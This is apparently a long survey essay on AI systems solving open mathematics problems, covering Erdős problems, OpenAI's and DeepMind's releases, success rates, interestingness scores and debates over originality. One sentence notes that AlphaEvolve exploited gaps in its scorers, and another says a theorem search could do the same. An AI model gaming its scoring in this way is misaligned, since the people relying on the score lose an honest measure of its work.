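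Many NP problems gain nothing even in theory. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that translating a problem into 3-SAT can add so many variables that the speed-up disappears. This happens with the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Vertex cover asks for a small set of points in a network that touches every link, and *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists it among the problems that do get faster algorithms. No such speed-up is known if the chosen points must also be connected to each other.

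Fortnow also mentions an observation by Bernardo Subercaseaux that is relevant to proofs. If a simple computer can check a candidate solution in T steps, the new algorithm can find one in about 2^(T(log log T)³/√log T) steps, ignoring constants. Trying every proof of n symbols takes about 2^(cn) steps. So the new method is faster only if T exceeds n by no more than a factor of roughly √log n, which means that checking a proof can take only slightly longer than reading it.

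Researchers had used ETH to show that hundreds of other problems were hard, and those arguments now need a different assumption. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) recommends a weaker one from 1990, which rules out algorithms that take 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1. The new algorithms don't contradict it, because they divide the exponent by a factor that grows more slowly than any power of n. Many of the old results survive with slightly smaller exponents. For example, ETH ruled out algorithms substantially faster than 2^√n for traveling salesman problems on points in a plane, and the 1990 hypothesis still rules out 2^(n^0.49).

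P versus NP remains open. Proving P and NP equal this way would require reducing the exponent to a constant times log n, which is far smaller than any exponent the new algorithms achieve.

### Why worst cases are a weak guide

All these limits concern the hardest problem of each size, or every possible statement at once. Mathematicians choose questions that seem structured, and they can usually build on related theorems. A prover that failed on almost all statements could still succeed on most of the ones people care about. For example, a model found the refutation of ETH with 14 million tokens, in a space far too large to search blindly.

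Gowers studied this question well before language models could do research mathematics. In 2013, he and Mohan Ganesalingam described a program that solved routine exercises by imitating the steps a person would take instead of trying many possibilities. In 2022, he asked how people find proofs when no general method exists. His working answer was that people rarely search blindly, because most steps in a good proof have a reason that someone could have spotted beforehand. Reasoning models fit this description fairly well, since they try far fewer steps than a tree search and choose each one more carefully.

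The formal limits also apply to people. No mathematician has a procedure that settles every statement, and a theorem whose shortest proof has 10^30 steps is out of reach for people and computers alike. These limits rule out a universal prover, but they are no reason to expect people to stay ahead of machines.

The objection that science gives a search no goal is harder to answer. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, expect that mathematicians will still be needed to formulate and prioritize questions even if AI becomes so good at research that human help makes little difference. They add that AI may eventually become better at this too.

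### Programs that propose conjectures

Computer scientists have been trying to automate the choice of questions for fifty years. In 1976, Douglas Lenat described AM, a program that used hand-written rules to judge which mathematical ideas were interesting. Critics disputed how much AM had actually done, and Pantsar reports that researchers later largely ignored the approach. *Flood and Harvest* (2026) cites a later program, HR, which used measures of novelty, plausibility and interest as it invented concepts, made conjectures about them and tried to prove them. Language models have revived the idea. *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026) introduces HypothesiX, which generates conjectures and scores how far from trivial they are.

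In *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures*, Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 a more structured way to work. Starting from one paper, the agent follows citations to related papers and records each theorem's setting, assumptions and conclusion. It then links the theorems and notes what changed from one to the next. A pattern in these changes may suggest the next step.

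One starting paper had a theorem about relabeling finitely many positions in Wythoff Nim, a game in which players take counters from two piles. An agent without the method made a conjecture about relabeling a rectangle of positions in the same game. The agent using the method connected the theorem with an earlier result and proposed that the same thing happens in a family of such games.

Three language models compared conjectures from the two kinds of agent for each of 30 papers. Of the 90 judgments, 50 favored the structured agent's conjecture, 29 favored the other agent's, and 11 showed no consistent preference. A mathematician who had written 12 of the papers compared the conjectures without knowing which agent had produced each, and preferred the structured agent's for eight.

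The evidence is suggestive at best. The three models' judgments of the same pair are not independent, and when Kambhamettu and colleagues counted each paper once, a difference this large could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.13). The models also rated the structured agent's conjectures as more ambitious but less plausible. The experiment measured only judgments of the conjectures, not whether they were true or led to further discoveries.

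### Scoring how interesting a theorem is

A search needs a score it can compute millions of times. The best recent attempt at one comes from *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026), which used choices mathematicians had already made in Mathlib, the main library of Lean proofs. Contributors had marked 3,205 theorems as the main results of their files, and others had put theorems on curated lists or named them.

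Gangloff described each theorem by measurable features, such as the length of its statement and proof, the height of the chain of earlier results beneath it, and the number of fields it draws on. A theorem's score is a weighted sum of these features, with the weights fitted to mathematicians' choices. The test pairs a theorem that mathematicians had singled out with one from the same field that they had not, and measures how often the first scores higher. Guessing gives 0.5, and ranking every pair correctly gives 1.

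| Basis for the ranking | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length relative to statement length | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Height of the chain of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Use by later theorems | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| All features known once the proof exists | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| A language model shown only the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
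| Those features plus the language model | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The features predicted mathematicians' choices without information about how later theorems used the result. In another test, Gangloff trained the score on the curated lists as they stood at an earlier date. Theorems that curators added up to two and a half years later typically ranked above 87% to 89% of those not yet on the lists. A few thousand examples were enough for a useful score, which partly answers Pantsar's worry about training data.

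Mathematicians also agreed more than one might expect. A single set of weights had 91% to 99% of the predictive power of weights fitted separately to each kind of choice, and giving each field its own weights did not improve the predictions.

The method works much less well outside formal libraries. In ordinary research papers, where a proof's dependencies are mostly implicit, a predictor using only features of the statement scored 0.529 at identifying which results appear in the introduction, compared with 0.669 for a language model.

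Predicting what people have picked is also easier than guiding a search for new theorems. The score is higher for short statements with long proofs, so a search could find statements that score well but are of little interest, much as AlphaEvolve exploited gaps in its scorers. For example, the value of a far-off digit of π takes one line to state and a long calculation to prove, but few people would find it interesting as a theorem.

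Gangloff tested a related weakness by having a language model write duller variants, such as special cases and weaker versions, of theorems that mathematicians had singled out. At first the score picked the original in 62% of the groups, but mostly because of the text just before the theorem in its file, which the contributor had written to lead up to it. Without that text, the score picked the original 33% of the time, compared with 21% for random guessing, and this small advantage did not carry over to new kinds of variant.

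The importance of definitions was even harder to predict. The features available when someone writes a definition scored 0.609 at predicting which definitions contributors would mark as important, and the language model scored 0.549. Later use predicted this better, at 0.677. Gangloff concludes that people value theorems for their content and definitions for what they make possible. This supports Bessis's argument, because the score is weakest on the part of mathematics that he found hardest.

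Gangloff suggests that an exploring program could keep new definitions provisionally and judge them by their use. This can take people years. Bessis posted his definitions in 2006, and the 700-page book that adopted their language came out in 2015. A system that proves theorems quickly might shorten the wait by trying each definition on many problems at once, but Gangloff did not test this.

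## Which open problems AI has solved, and how often it succeeds

Nearly all the problems AI has solved so far were ones people had already posed, as we would expect if AI can answer questions but not choose them. To judge how often AI succeeds, we also need to know how many problems the developers tried, which they often don't report, and whether the solved problems were really open. The first big announcement went wrong because the problems it said AI had solved were not open.

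### Solutions that already existed

Paul Erdős left more than a thousand mathematical problems when he died in 1996. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, mistakenly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems, when it had found their solutions in published papers. Bloom objected that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and Weil deleted the post.

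The searches were still useful. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, they began when Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University noticed that problem 339 looked too easy to be open. He asked ChatGPT, which gave him a reference to a solution. With Mark Sellke of OpenAI, he then found solutions to nine other problems and partial solutions to 11 more. Google's Gemini later found that an offhand remark in a 1981 paper had settled problem 1089.

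By February 2026, AI tools had helped change the status of about 100 Erdős problems to solved, mostly by finding papers that already contained solutions. For comparison, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* counts 111 status changes from January 2024 through August 2025, some of which also came from the discovery of old solutions.

### The first new proofs

On Christmas Day 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted that a language model had solved Erdős problem 333. He and his friend Liam Price believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved by itself, but within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved it in 1977. Ten days later the pair had the GPT-5.2 Pro argument for problem 728 that Aristotle turned into a Lean proof, and nobody could find an earlier solution.

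They had noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when told that a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make each problem sound easier than it was. Price had a fresh copy of the chatbot check every solution, and repeated this until the solution seemed to hold up. By May 2026 the two had co-authored a paper with Terence Tao and others resolving problem 1196, which is about how large, in a certain sense, a set of whole numbers can be if none of them divides another.

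These successes came amid many failures. In January a team led by Google DeepMind ran Gemini on 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's site listed as open. Gemini solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more, so even then, most of the "open" problems that AI could settle had already been solved.

Models also produced wrong proofs very confidently. In February, 11 mathematicians set a public challenge called First Proof, with ten problems whose solutions they had found but not yet published. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organizers, told Scientific American that a model will offer a solution 90% of the time. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto looked at many of the early entries and found most of them bogus.

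Erdős problems also suit language models. Most are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where models have done best, and many are isolated questions that few people had worked on. Stronger evidence of AI's ability had to come from a problem that experts cared about and had tried hard to solve.

### The unit distance problem

OpenAI announced such a result on May 20, 2026. It concerns Erdős's 1946 question of how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart.

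In a square grid of n points with spacing 1, each point away from the edge has four neighbors at distance 1. Every pair involves two points, so there are about 2n pairs. Shrinking the spacing to 1/5 raises this to about 6n, because 3² + 4² = 5² and each point away from the edge is now one unit from 12 others. Four of them lie five steps away along the grid lines, and eight lie three steps away in one direction and four in the other. Erdős showed that finer grids, chosen in this way, make the number of pairs grow slightly faster than n. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs is below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough.

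The conjecture is false. According to *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a blog post by the company noze, an internal OpenAI model found an infinite family of arrangements with n^(1+δ) pairs for a fixed δ. The model used algebraic number theory, which nobody had successfully applied to this problem.

Nine mathematicians examined the proof and published a streamlined version with their comments. One of them, Timothy Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the paper without hesitation if a person had submitted it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. Other mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks. Bloom and three colleagues used related techniques to disprove the real-number version of another Erdős conjecture, that a set of numbers can't have both few different sums and few different products.

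### Ten results in August

The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* lists July announcements that the 30-year-old Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture and a 153-year-old conjecture of Maxwell are false. Also that summer, Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which states, roughly, that if a set of polynomial formulas changes volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere, other polynomial formulas can undo it.

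On August 1, OpenAI released ten results from an early version of GPT-6 Astra. They included tighter limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space and a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture about infinite groups.

Ehrhart's volume problem is to find the largest volume a shape without dents can have when its center of mass is a point with whole-number coordinates and no other such point lies inside it. In the plane, the largest area is 4.5, which the triangle with corners (−1, −1), (2, −1) and (−1, 2) achieves. OpenAI's model determined the maximum volume in every dimension.

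Another result settled a central question about groups. A group is a collection of reversible operations, such as the rotations of a cube, in which combining any two gives an operation in the collection. A group is sofic if reshufflings of a finite set of points can imitate any finite part of it to any desired accuracy. Combining the reshufflings for two operations must give the reshuffling for their combination at nearly every point, and the reshufflings for different operations must send nearly every point to different places.

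The whole numbers under addition pass this test. Suppose a million points are arranged in a circle, and the number k moves every point k places around. Moving two places and then three is the same as moving five, and two different small numbers never send a point to the same place. Nobody had found a group that failed the test, and mathematicians had proved several conjectures only for groups that pass it. OpenAI's model constructed a group that fails. Some finite part of it cannot be imitated beyond a certain accuracy, however many points one uses.

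Lean verified all ten results. The release also names the 12 main theorems in the Lean code, so a reader can check that they state the right thing by reading 12 statements instead of 249 pages, as noze points out.

Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's estimate that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in total. Willison (2026) had read that figure as the cost of each solution. The announcement gave less information about failures than about successes. Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company had also tried other major problems without success, but he didn't say how many. A commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI guessed that the ten were at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures OpenAI had tried.

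Alpöge then gave the same ten problems to Claude Fable, with a generic prompt and no internet access, and had five solutions within a day. This suggests that by August older models could already solve a number of well-known problems that nobody had thought to give them. It doesn't show that Fable could solve half of all major open problems, because it was already known that another model could solve these ten, and nobody knew that about a problem taken from the literature.

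### The October release

OpenAI's October 6 release was the first on this scale to include the number of attempts. OpenAI gave about 4,000 problems to the internal model behind its Navier–Stokes proof and published 722 manuscripts on 372 of them. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

Some of the 372 are only partial. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI described 63% as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. A complete Lean proof accompanied 42%. The success rate therefore depends on what counts as a success:

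| What counts | Number of problems | Share of about 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| A result with a complete Lean proof at release | about 156 | 3.9% |

Even the lowest figure is remarkable, because the list included problems that had occupied whole research communities. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) picks out several in theoretical computer science, including the Unique Games Conjecture. It concerns puzzles in which each rule links two unknowns, so that the value of one determines the value of the other. The conjecture states that, if the unknowns can take enough values, it is as hard as any problem in NP to tell a puzzle in which 99% of the rules can hold together from one in which at most 1% can. It follows that, for many practical problems, the best known approximation methods can't be improved unless P equals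 NP. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward a proof for as long as he had known her. OpenAI's proof has a Lean certificate.

Other results are small improvements that matter because they pass a limit nobody had passed before. The fast Fourier transform, which computers use to split a signal into frequencies, takes about n log n steps for n measurements. Nobody had beaten that since the 1960s. The new method takes about n(log n)^0.9999999999999 steps, though the number of nines is approximate. With that exponent, it saves about one step in three trillion for a billion measurements, before counting any extra overhead.

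*OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists a result related to the unit distance problem. The result shows that five colors are not enough to color the plane so that points one unit apart always have different colors. Seven colors were already known to be enough, so the minimum is six or seven.

### Errors and repairs

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and that the other two used a construction from it. By October 10, OpenAI had also repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal for new mathematics. The withdrawal rate is low, but experts could not have read most of the papers in four days, and OpenAI warned that some results without Lean proofs could have problems.

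An error can spread when one new paper relies on another. The release includes an answer to a famous question about polynomial equations such as y² = x³ − 2, which has the whole-number solution x = 3, y = 5. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every such equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. OpenAI's 62-page proof extends this to solutions in fractions. It depends on two other new results from the release, which nobody had confirmed by October 10.

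When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. The match is easier to check for some results than for others. One of the biggest results is that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Its Lean statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function in Lean's standard library, so a mistake in it is unlikely. OpenAI has said that this result did not come from its standard procedure, so it probably took much more computing than the average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

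A proof of the full Riemann hypothesis superseded that result within seven weeks. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that the proof's Lean code is 17 million lines long.

### Yang–Mills and class groups

OpenAI published a proof of half of another Millennium Prize problem on October 26, the same day it released its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists have used it successfully for decades, often by replacing space and time with finer and finer grids. But nobody had proved that a mathematically well-defined quantum theory in four dimensions underlies these calculations.

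OpenAI's system proved that quantum Yang-Mills theory exists in its pure form, which leaves out quarks, and a computer checked the proof. Five outside experts accepted it in November in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), but said OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work it rests on. The other half of the prize problem is to prove the "mass gap", which means that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero. This was still open in late November, according to Kagan-Kans (2026) in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*.

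DeepMind followed on December 2 with a result about how numbers factor. Every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, but this can fail in larger number systems. Among numbers of the form a + b√−5, where a and b are integers, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these factors breaks down further. A number system's class group measures how badly unique factorization fails and has only one member when factorization is unique.

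In the 1980s, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how often each kind of class group should appear. For number systems built from the square root of a negative number, for example, the size of the class group should be a multiple of 3 about 44% of the time. Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that a team of Gemini agents, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, proved one case of the conjecture and that a computer checked the main theorems. In February, Pagano had told Scientific American that Erdős problems were not a great test and that AI should try problems of broader interest.

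### Why the success rate depends on the list

The rates that developers have reported differ by a factor of about 15.

| Problems | Attempted | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problems listed as open (DeepMind, January 2026) | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
| Erdős problems already stated in Lean (AlphaProof Nexus, May 2026) | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| Conjectures about number sequences (AlphaProof Nexus, May 2026) | 492 | 44 | 8.9% |
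| OpenAI's list, full solutions only (October 2026) | about 4,000 | about 234 | 5.9% |

Better models explain part of the difference, but AlphaProof Nexus's success rate was three and a half times as high on the number sequences as on the Erdős problems. OpenAI's figures vary even more. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%, against 9.3% in October. The drop is more likely due to a harder list of problems than to a worse model.

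Some problems are open because generations of experts failed to solve them, and others because hardly anyone tried. Suppose a model can solve 20% of neglected problems and 2% of well-studied ones. On a list of 3,000 neglected and 1,000 well-studied problems, it would solve 620, or 15.5%. On a list of 1,000 neglected and 3,000 well-studied problems, the same model would solve 260, or 6.5%. One mathematician whom Mowshowitz quotes found AI's results in other fields astonishing, but joked that in his own field the AI had only beaten "dan", the one person who had tried seriously in the past decade.

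Fame doesn't necessarily make a problem harder for AI, however. OpenAI got results on 90 of the 500 most important open problems in a ranking by ProofAtlas, a website that tracks mathematical results. Even if it tried all 500, it got results on 18% of them, about twice its overall rate. It may have put more effort into these problems, as it did for the zeta function. The ranking is also rough. Language models made it by comparing problems in pairs, and ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) warns that it is not an expert consensus.

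A model that fails to solve a problem in three hours may still solve it with a larger computing budget. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an average October result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failed attempts cost the same, OpenAI spent about $1,100 to $11,000 for each published result and $1,700 to $17,000 for each full solution. The Navier–Stokes proof cost far more than that.

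Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the October test, because the model is not public and the company released prompts for only ten of the results. The mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release had asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on closed models. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI refused, arguing that it needs such tests to develop tools for science.

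### A list chosen in advance

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tried to avoid these difficulties by choosing problems before any model solves them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* describes the first version of the set, which had 14 open problems. Professional mathematicians contributed problems from their own research and rated how much a solution would matter, from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough". They also guessed how long the best-placed expert would need for an even chance of solving each problem, with answers ranging from a week to ten years. The group says the set provides "something of a 'denominator'" for AI's successes (Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*).

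A program can check any proposed solution to these problems. One asks for a polynomial of degree 23 with a particular set of symmetries, which is very hard to find but quick to check. Another asks for an algorithm that determines whether a knot can be untied by passing the string through itself once.

When Epoch first tried the problems on GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, the models could solve easier variants with known answers but made little progress on the open problems themselves. They sometimes identified a problem as open and stopped working on it, as Barreto and Price had seen. According to the comment on Understanding AI, the set had grown to 50 problems by early August 2026, and AI had solved three, mostly less interesting ones. That 6% is close to the share of full solutions in OpenAI's October release, but it predates the release and the stronger model that produced its solutions.

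Epoch's list leaves out problems that call for a new theory, because a short program must be able to check each solution, and such solutions are usually concrete objects or algorithms. A perfect score may also be impossible. Epoch wanted problems that were at least 80% likely to have a solution of the required form, but contributors often gave estimates between 50% and 80%.

### The hundred most-discussed problems

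In December, a broader count, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and checked how many had been resolved. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when at most four were resolved in any one year.

A problem counts whether or not any lab tried it, so developers can't improve the figure by leaving out their failures. But the number of mentions measures a problem's fame, and it favors problems with distinctive names that other papers cite as assumptions. One proof can also settle several famous problems. For example, a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis also settles the original hypothesis and the problem of Landau–Siegel zeros. The count doesn't measure what AI can do alone, since djbinder describes the recent solutions as coming from AI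 or from people with heavy AI assistance. These weaknesses couldn't plausibly explain a jump from four problems in the best year to 32 in six months.

djbinder also tested the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. The successes of early summer had encouraged it, because the unit distance, Jacobian and Maxwell conjectures all turned out to be false. A counterexample can be a single object that a computer finds by trying many candidates, while a proof has to cover every case, so a record made up of counterexamples would suggest a fairly narrow ability. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, though, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results people had obtained over the previous decade. OpenAI's October release had a similar share, with 78 counterexamples among its 372 results.

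## Have language models had original mathematical ideas?

The number of problems that models have solved doesn't show whether the solutions contained new ideas. A model trained on most of published mathematics could settle hundreds of open questions by finding the right existing method for each. An original insight is an idea that experts did not have, could not have looked up, and find useful beyond the problem at hand. Recognizing one requires people who know the field's literature well enough to tell that the idea is not already in it.

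### What skeptics wanted to see in early 2025

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised the best-known version of the doubt that language models have had original ideas. They had memorized a large part of what people have written, yet he did not know of a single new connection they had made that led to a discovery. He thought a moderately intelligent person who had memorized that much would keep noticing things, for instance that a symptom shared by two conditions points to a cure.

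Early in 2025, people on the forum LessWrong argued over whether language models had produced any novel insights. One proposed example was a secondhand story about a chemist who was stuck on a synthesis step and got a plausible explanation from a model. Some participants wanted to see a theorem that somebody cared about. Others pointed out that even a random-word generator will eventually produce an insight, so they asked for models to produce insights as often as human scientists do. The strictest standard proposed was a new mathematical concept that mathematicians find interesting enough to use.

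Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, wants models to ask new questions. According to Fortune (2025), he finds mastering Go impressive but considers inventing the game a bigger challenge, which he compares to asking a truly original question in science. He called the models of the time "yes-men on servers" because they were agreeable and unlikely to challenge assumptions. A proof of a famous conjecture would meet Patel's standard but not Wolf's, because a person posed the conjecture.

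### From forgotten results to new concepts

These standards differ partly because originality comes in degrees.

| Grade | What the solver does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Finds a result that experts had forgotten or overlooked | GPT-5 finding published solutions to "open" Erdős problems |
| Transfer | Applies a known method where nobody had used it | Algebraic number theory in the unit distance problem |
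| Combination | Joins methods that nobody had joined | René Descartes using algebra to do geometry |
| New concept | Introduces an object or technique that the literature lacks | Évariste Galois studying equations through the symmetries of their solutions |

The boundaries between the table's categories are blurry, especially between transfer across distant fields and combination, but the table describes fairly well how opinion changed. Gowers (2026), in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, recalls that people could at first laugh off the Erdős solutions because so many were already in the literature. He changed his mind that May, when the model produced what he considered PhD-level research in about an hour, with no serious mathematical input from him. Much good doctoral work applies a known method in a new setting, so this result shows that models could transfer methods, but not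 necessarily that they could do more.

### A quarter of the strip

OpenAI's October result on the zeta function, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, is a better test because specialists have examined the proof in detail. The relevant zeros all lie in a vertical strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, and the full hypothesis is that they all lie on the center line, at 1/2. Leech and colleagues explain that mathematicians had only been able to exclude zeros from a thin sliver of the strip, which keeps narrowing with height. The new proof excludes every zero with real part above 7/8. Because the zeros are symmetric about the center line, it also excludes those below 1/8, so a quarter of the strip is now known to contain no zeros.

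The result shows that the number of primes below x differs from the predicted number by at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10^80, the prediction is about 5 × 10^77 primes. Ignoring smaller factors, the new result limits the error to about 10^70, and the full hypothesis would limit it to about 10^40.

According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the proof needed no new concepts, although mathematicians had long expected that such a proof would. Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Leech and colleagues note that the paper proves a new sieve, a tool for limiting how large certain sums can be, and that its stated contribution is making two existing comparison methods compatible.

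Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł had developed some of the old ideas for a problem about cubic Gauss sums. Each of these sums is formed by dividing the cubes 0³, 1³, 2³ and so on by a prime p, marking the remainders as points around a circle, and adding up the arrows from the center to those points. As Quanta Magazine (2022) recounts, Roger Heath-Brown had shown that the total over all primes up to N can't be much bigger than N^(5/6), and he believed a sharper sieve would give the exact answer. Two decades later, Dunn and Radziwiłł found that answer, though they had to assume the generalized Riemann hypothesis. So OpenAI's model proved part of the Riemann hypothesis with tools from work that had assumed a stronger form of it. In Georgia Tech's *Dunn's Research Contributes to OpenAI's Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis*, Dunn said that seeing the tools in the proof was unexpected.

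On this evidence, the proof is a very good combination. The number theorist Frank Calegari, whom Leech and colleagues quote, said that nobody had imagined proving such a strong intermediate result without also proving the full hypothesis. Experts clearly did not have the idea and could not have looked it up. It was also useful beyond this case, since four other papers in OpenAI's release cite it and outside mathematicians soon built on it. The idea is therefore an original insight that easily meets Patel's standard.

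### Roman Sauer's trick

A few of OpenAI's proofs used a method that the mathematician Roman Sauer thought of almost as his personal signature. Sauer wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that mathematicians proverbially have only a few tricks that they reuse. One of his is to replace a manifold (a possibly curved space that looks flat up close) with a foliated object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time.

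Roughly, the new object is a stack of layers, each an unrolled copy of the original space, as a line is an unrolled circle. It comes with a way to measure what share of the layers has a given property. A mathematician can make different choices on different layers and average the results, which gives more freedom than making one choice on the original space.

Sauer and Sabine Braun had used this in a paper on curvature, and Hannah Alpert had extended their work in another paper. Both papers appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that Sauer thought "could not be farther apart". Sauer was stunned and called the solutions "deeply creative".

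The trick was already in print, so this was the transfer of a known method. But nobody could have looked up that it would work on these two problems, and the person best placed to notice had not. Sauer's verdict is a first reaction, given within two days of the release, when experts had barely begun to read it. But Sauer knows the method better than almost anyone, so this verdict on its use is more reliable than a general impression of the release.

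Quanta Magazine describes another result, in which an AI found a way to construct an object that, according to an influential 1996 paper, could not exist. Mathematicians now think the paper was wrong. Engel, a specialist in the area, expects them to generalize the construction into "a little bit of a zoo". The result bears on Wolf's complaint about yes-men. The model may not have set out to dispute the paper, but it would not have found the construction if it had deferred to the literature.

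### Theta lifts in place of derivatives

In the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, the long chain of theta lifts that replaced derivatives in Stepanov's method may be a new concept.

Alpöge gives enough detail to trace where the parts came from. OpenAI's October release included an argument against Landau–Siegel zeros, and he immediately recognized it as Stepanov's method with each zero counted only once. He then looked for a way to count zeros more than once. He and Claude first counted each zero twice, and more theta lifts then gave higher counts.

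Alpöge admits that he has little mastery of the kind of number theory the proof had moved into by then. This is fairly good evidence that the later steps were Claude's, because he could hardly have supplied them himself. He works for Anthropic, but he also credits a rival company's model with the argument he started from.

Theta lifts are decades old, but Claude's use of a chain of them in place of repeated differentiation is new. The idea could become a concept with its own name if other people find uses for it, though it is too early to know whether it will. Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument massively, and the simpler version may not use theta lifts.

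Kit Yates suggests in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) that the proof may be mathematics' Move 37. Calegari, writing as Persiflage (2026) in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, is less sure what kind of achievement it was. He borrows an analogy from the mathematician Daniel Litt, based on Jorge Luis Borges's story about a library of every possible book. The library contains a proof of every provable theorem, and in the analogy Alpöge took this one off the shelf. After a reader objected, Calegari agreed that the image made Alpöge sound too passive, and added that he didn't know how to judge the achievement. The analogy also makes finding the proof sound too easy, because almost every book in the library is gibberish and most of the work is in knowing where to look.

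### Gowers on the missing "nose"

In August 2026, a few days after OpenAI released its first ten results, Gowers (2026) published *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*. He thought it was wrong, or at least badly put, to say that models are good at finding counterexamples, even though nearly all of their most famous successes so far had been counterexamples.

Part of the trouble is that logic doesn't separate examples from theorems. Ivan Vinogradov proved that there is a number N such that, for every odd n above N, there are three primes that add up to n. Efim Gluskin's 1981 result is about norms, which are rules for measuring length. The distance between two norms measures how much one must distort lengths to turn one into the other, and in n dimensions it is at most n. Gluskin showed that there is a constant c above zero such that, for every n, there are two norms at least cn apart, and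 he found them by choosing at random. The two statements have nearly the same logical form, but mathematicians call Vinogradov's a theorem and Gluskin's an example.

Proving a statement often involves finding things too. Someone using induction, for example, may need to find a stronger statement that is easier to extend from one number to the next. If models were especially good at finding things that exist, that skill should help them with proofs as well.

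Whether an example counts as a counterexample depends on what people believed beforehand. Few experts strongly believed that all groups were sofic, so Gowers would rather say that OpenAI's model found the first non-sofic group than that it refuted a conjecture. Another of the ten results concerned how many points you can have, with every pair joined by a link in one of k colors, before a triangle of a single color must appear. With two colors, six points are enough to force one. The model showed that the number grows faster than exponentially in k. Gowers had once worked on an equivalent problem and had weakly expected this, so he saw the result as an example of something he had been looking for.

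His own explanation starts with two clear advantages of models: they know a great deal of mathematics, and they work fast enough to fail many times. They should therefore suit problems best approached by trying many fairly standard ideas until one works. Experts' reactions partly supported this explanation. Many were amazed at first, but decided on closer inspection that a suitable specialist with the right small hint could have found the argument.

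He applied this to the ways people look for examples. Models should do well at testing standard examples, choosing an object at random, or building one step by step to meet a list of easy requirements. Other ways need more judgment. A mathematician may leave the object almost unspecified, start proving that it works, and use the proof to work out what the object has to be. They may also try to prove that no example exists and study where the proof fails, or make a guess, find out what is wrong with it and correct it.

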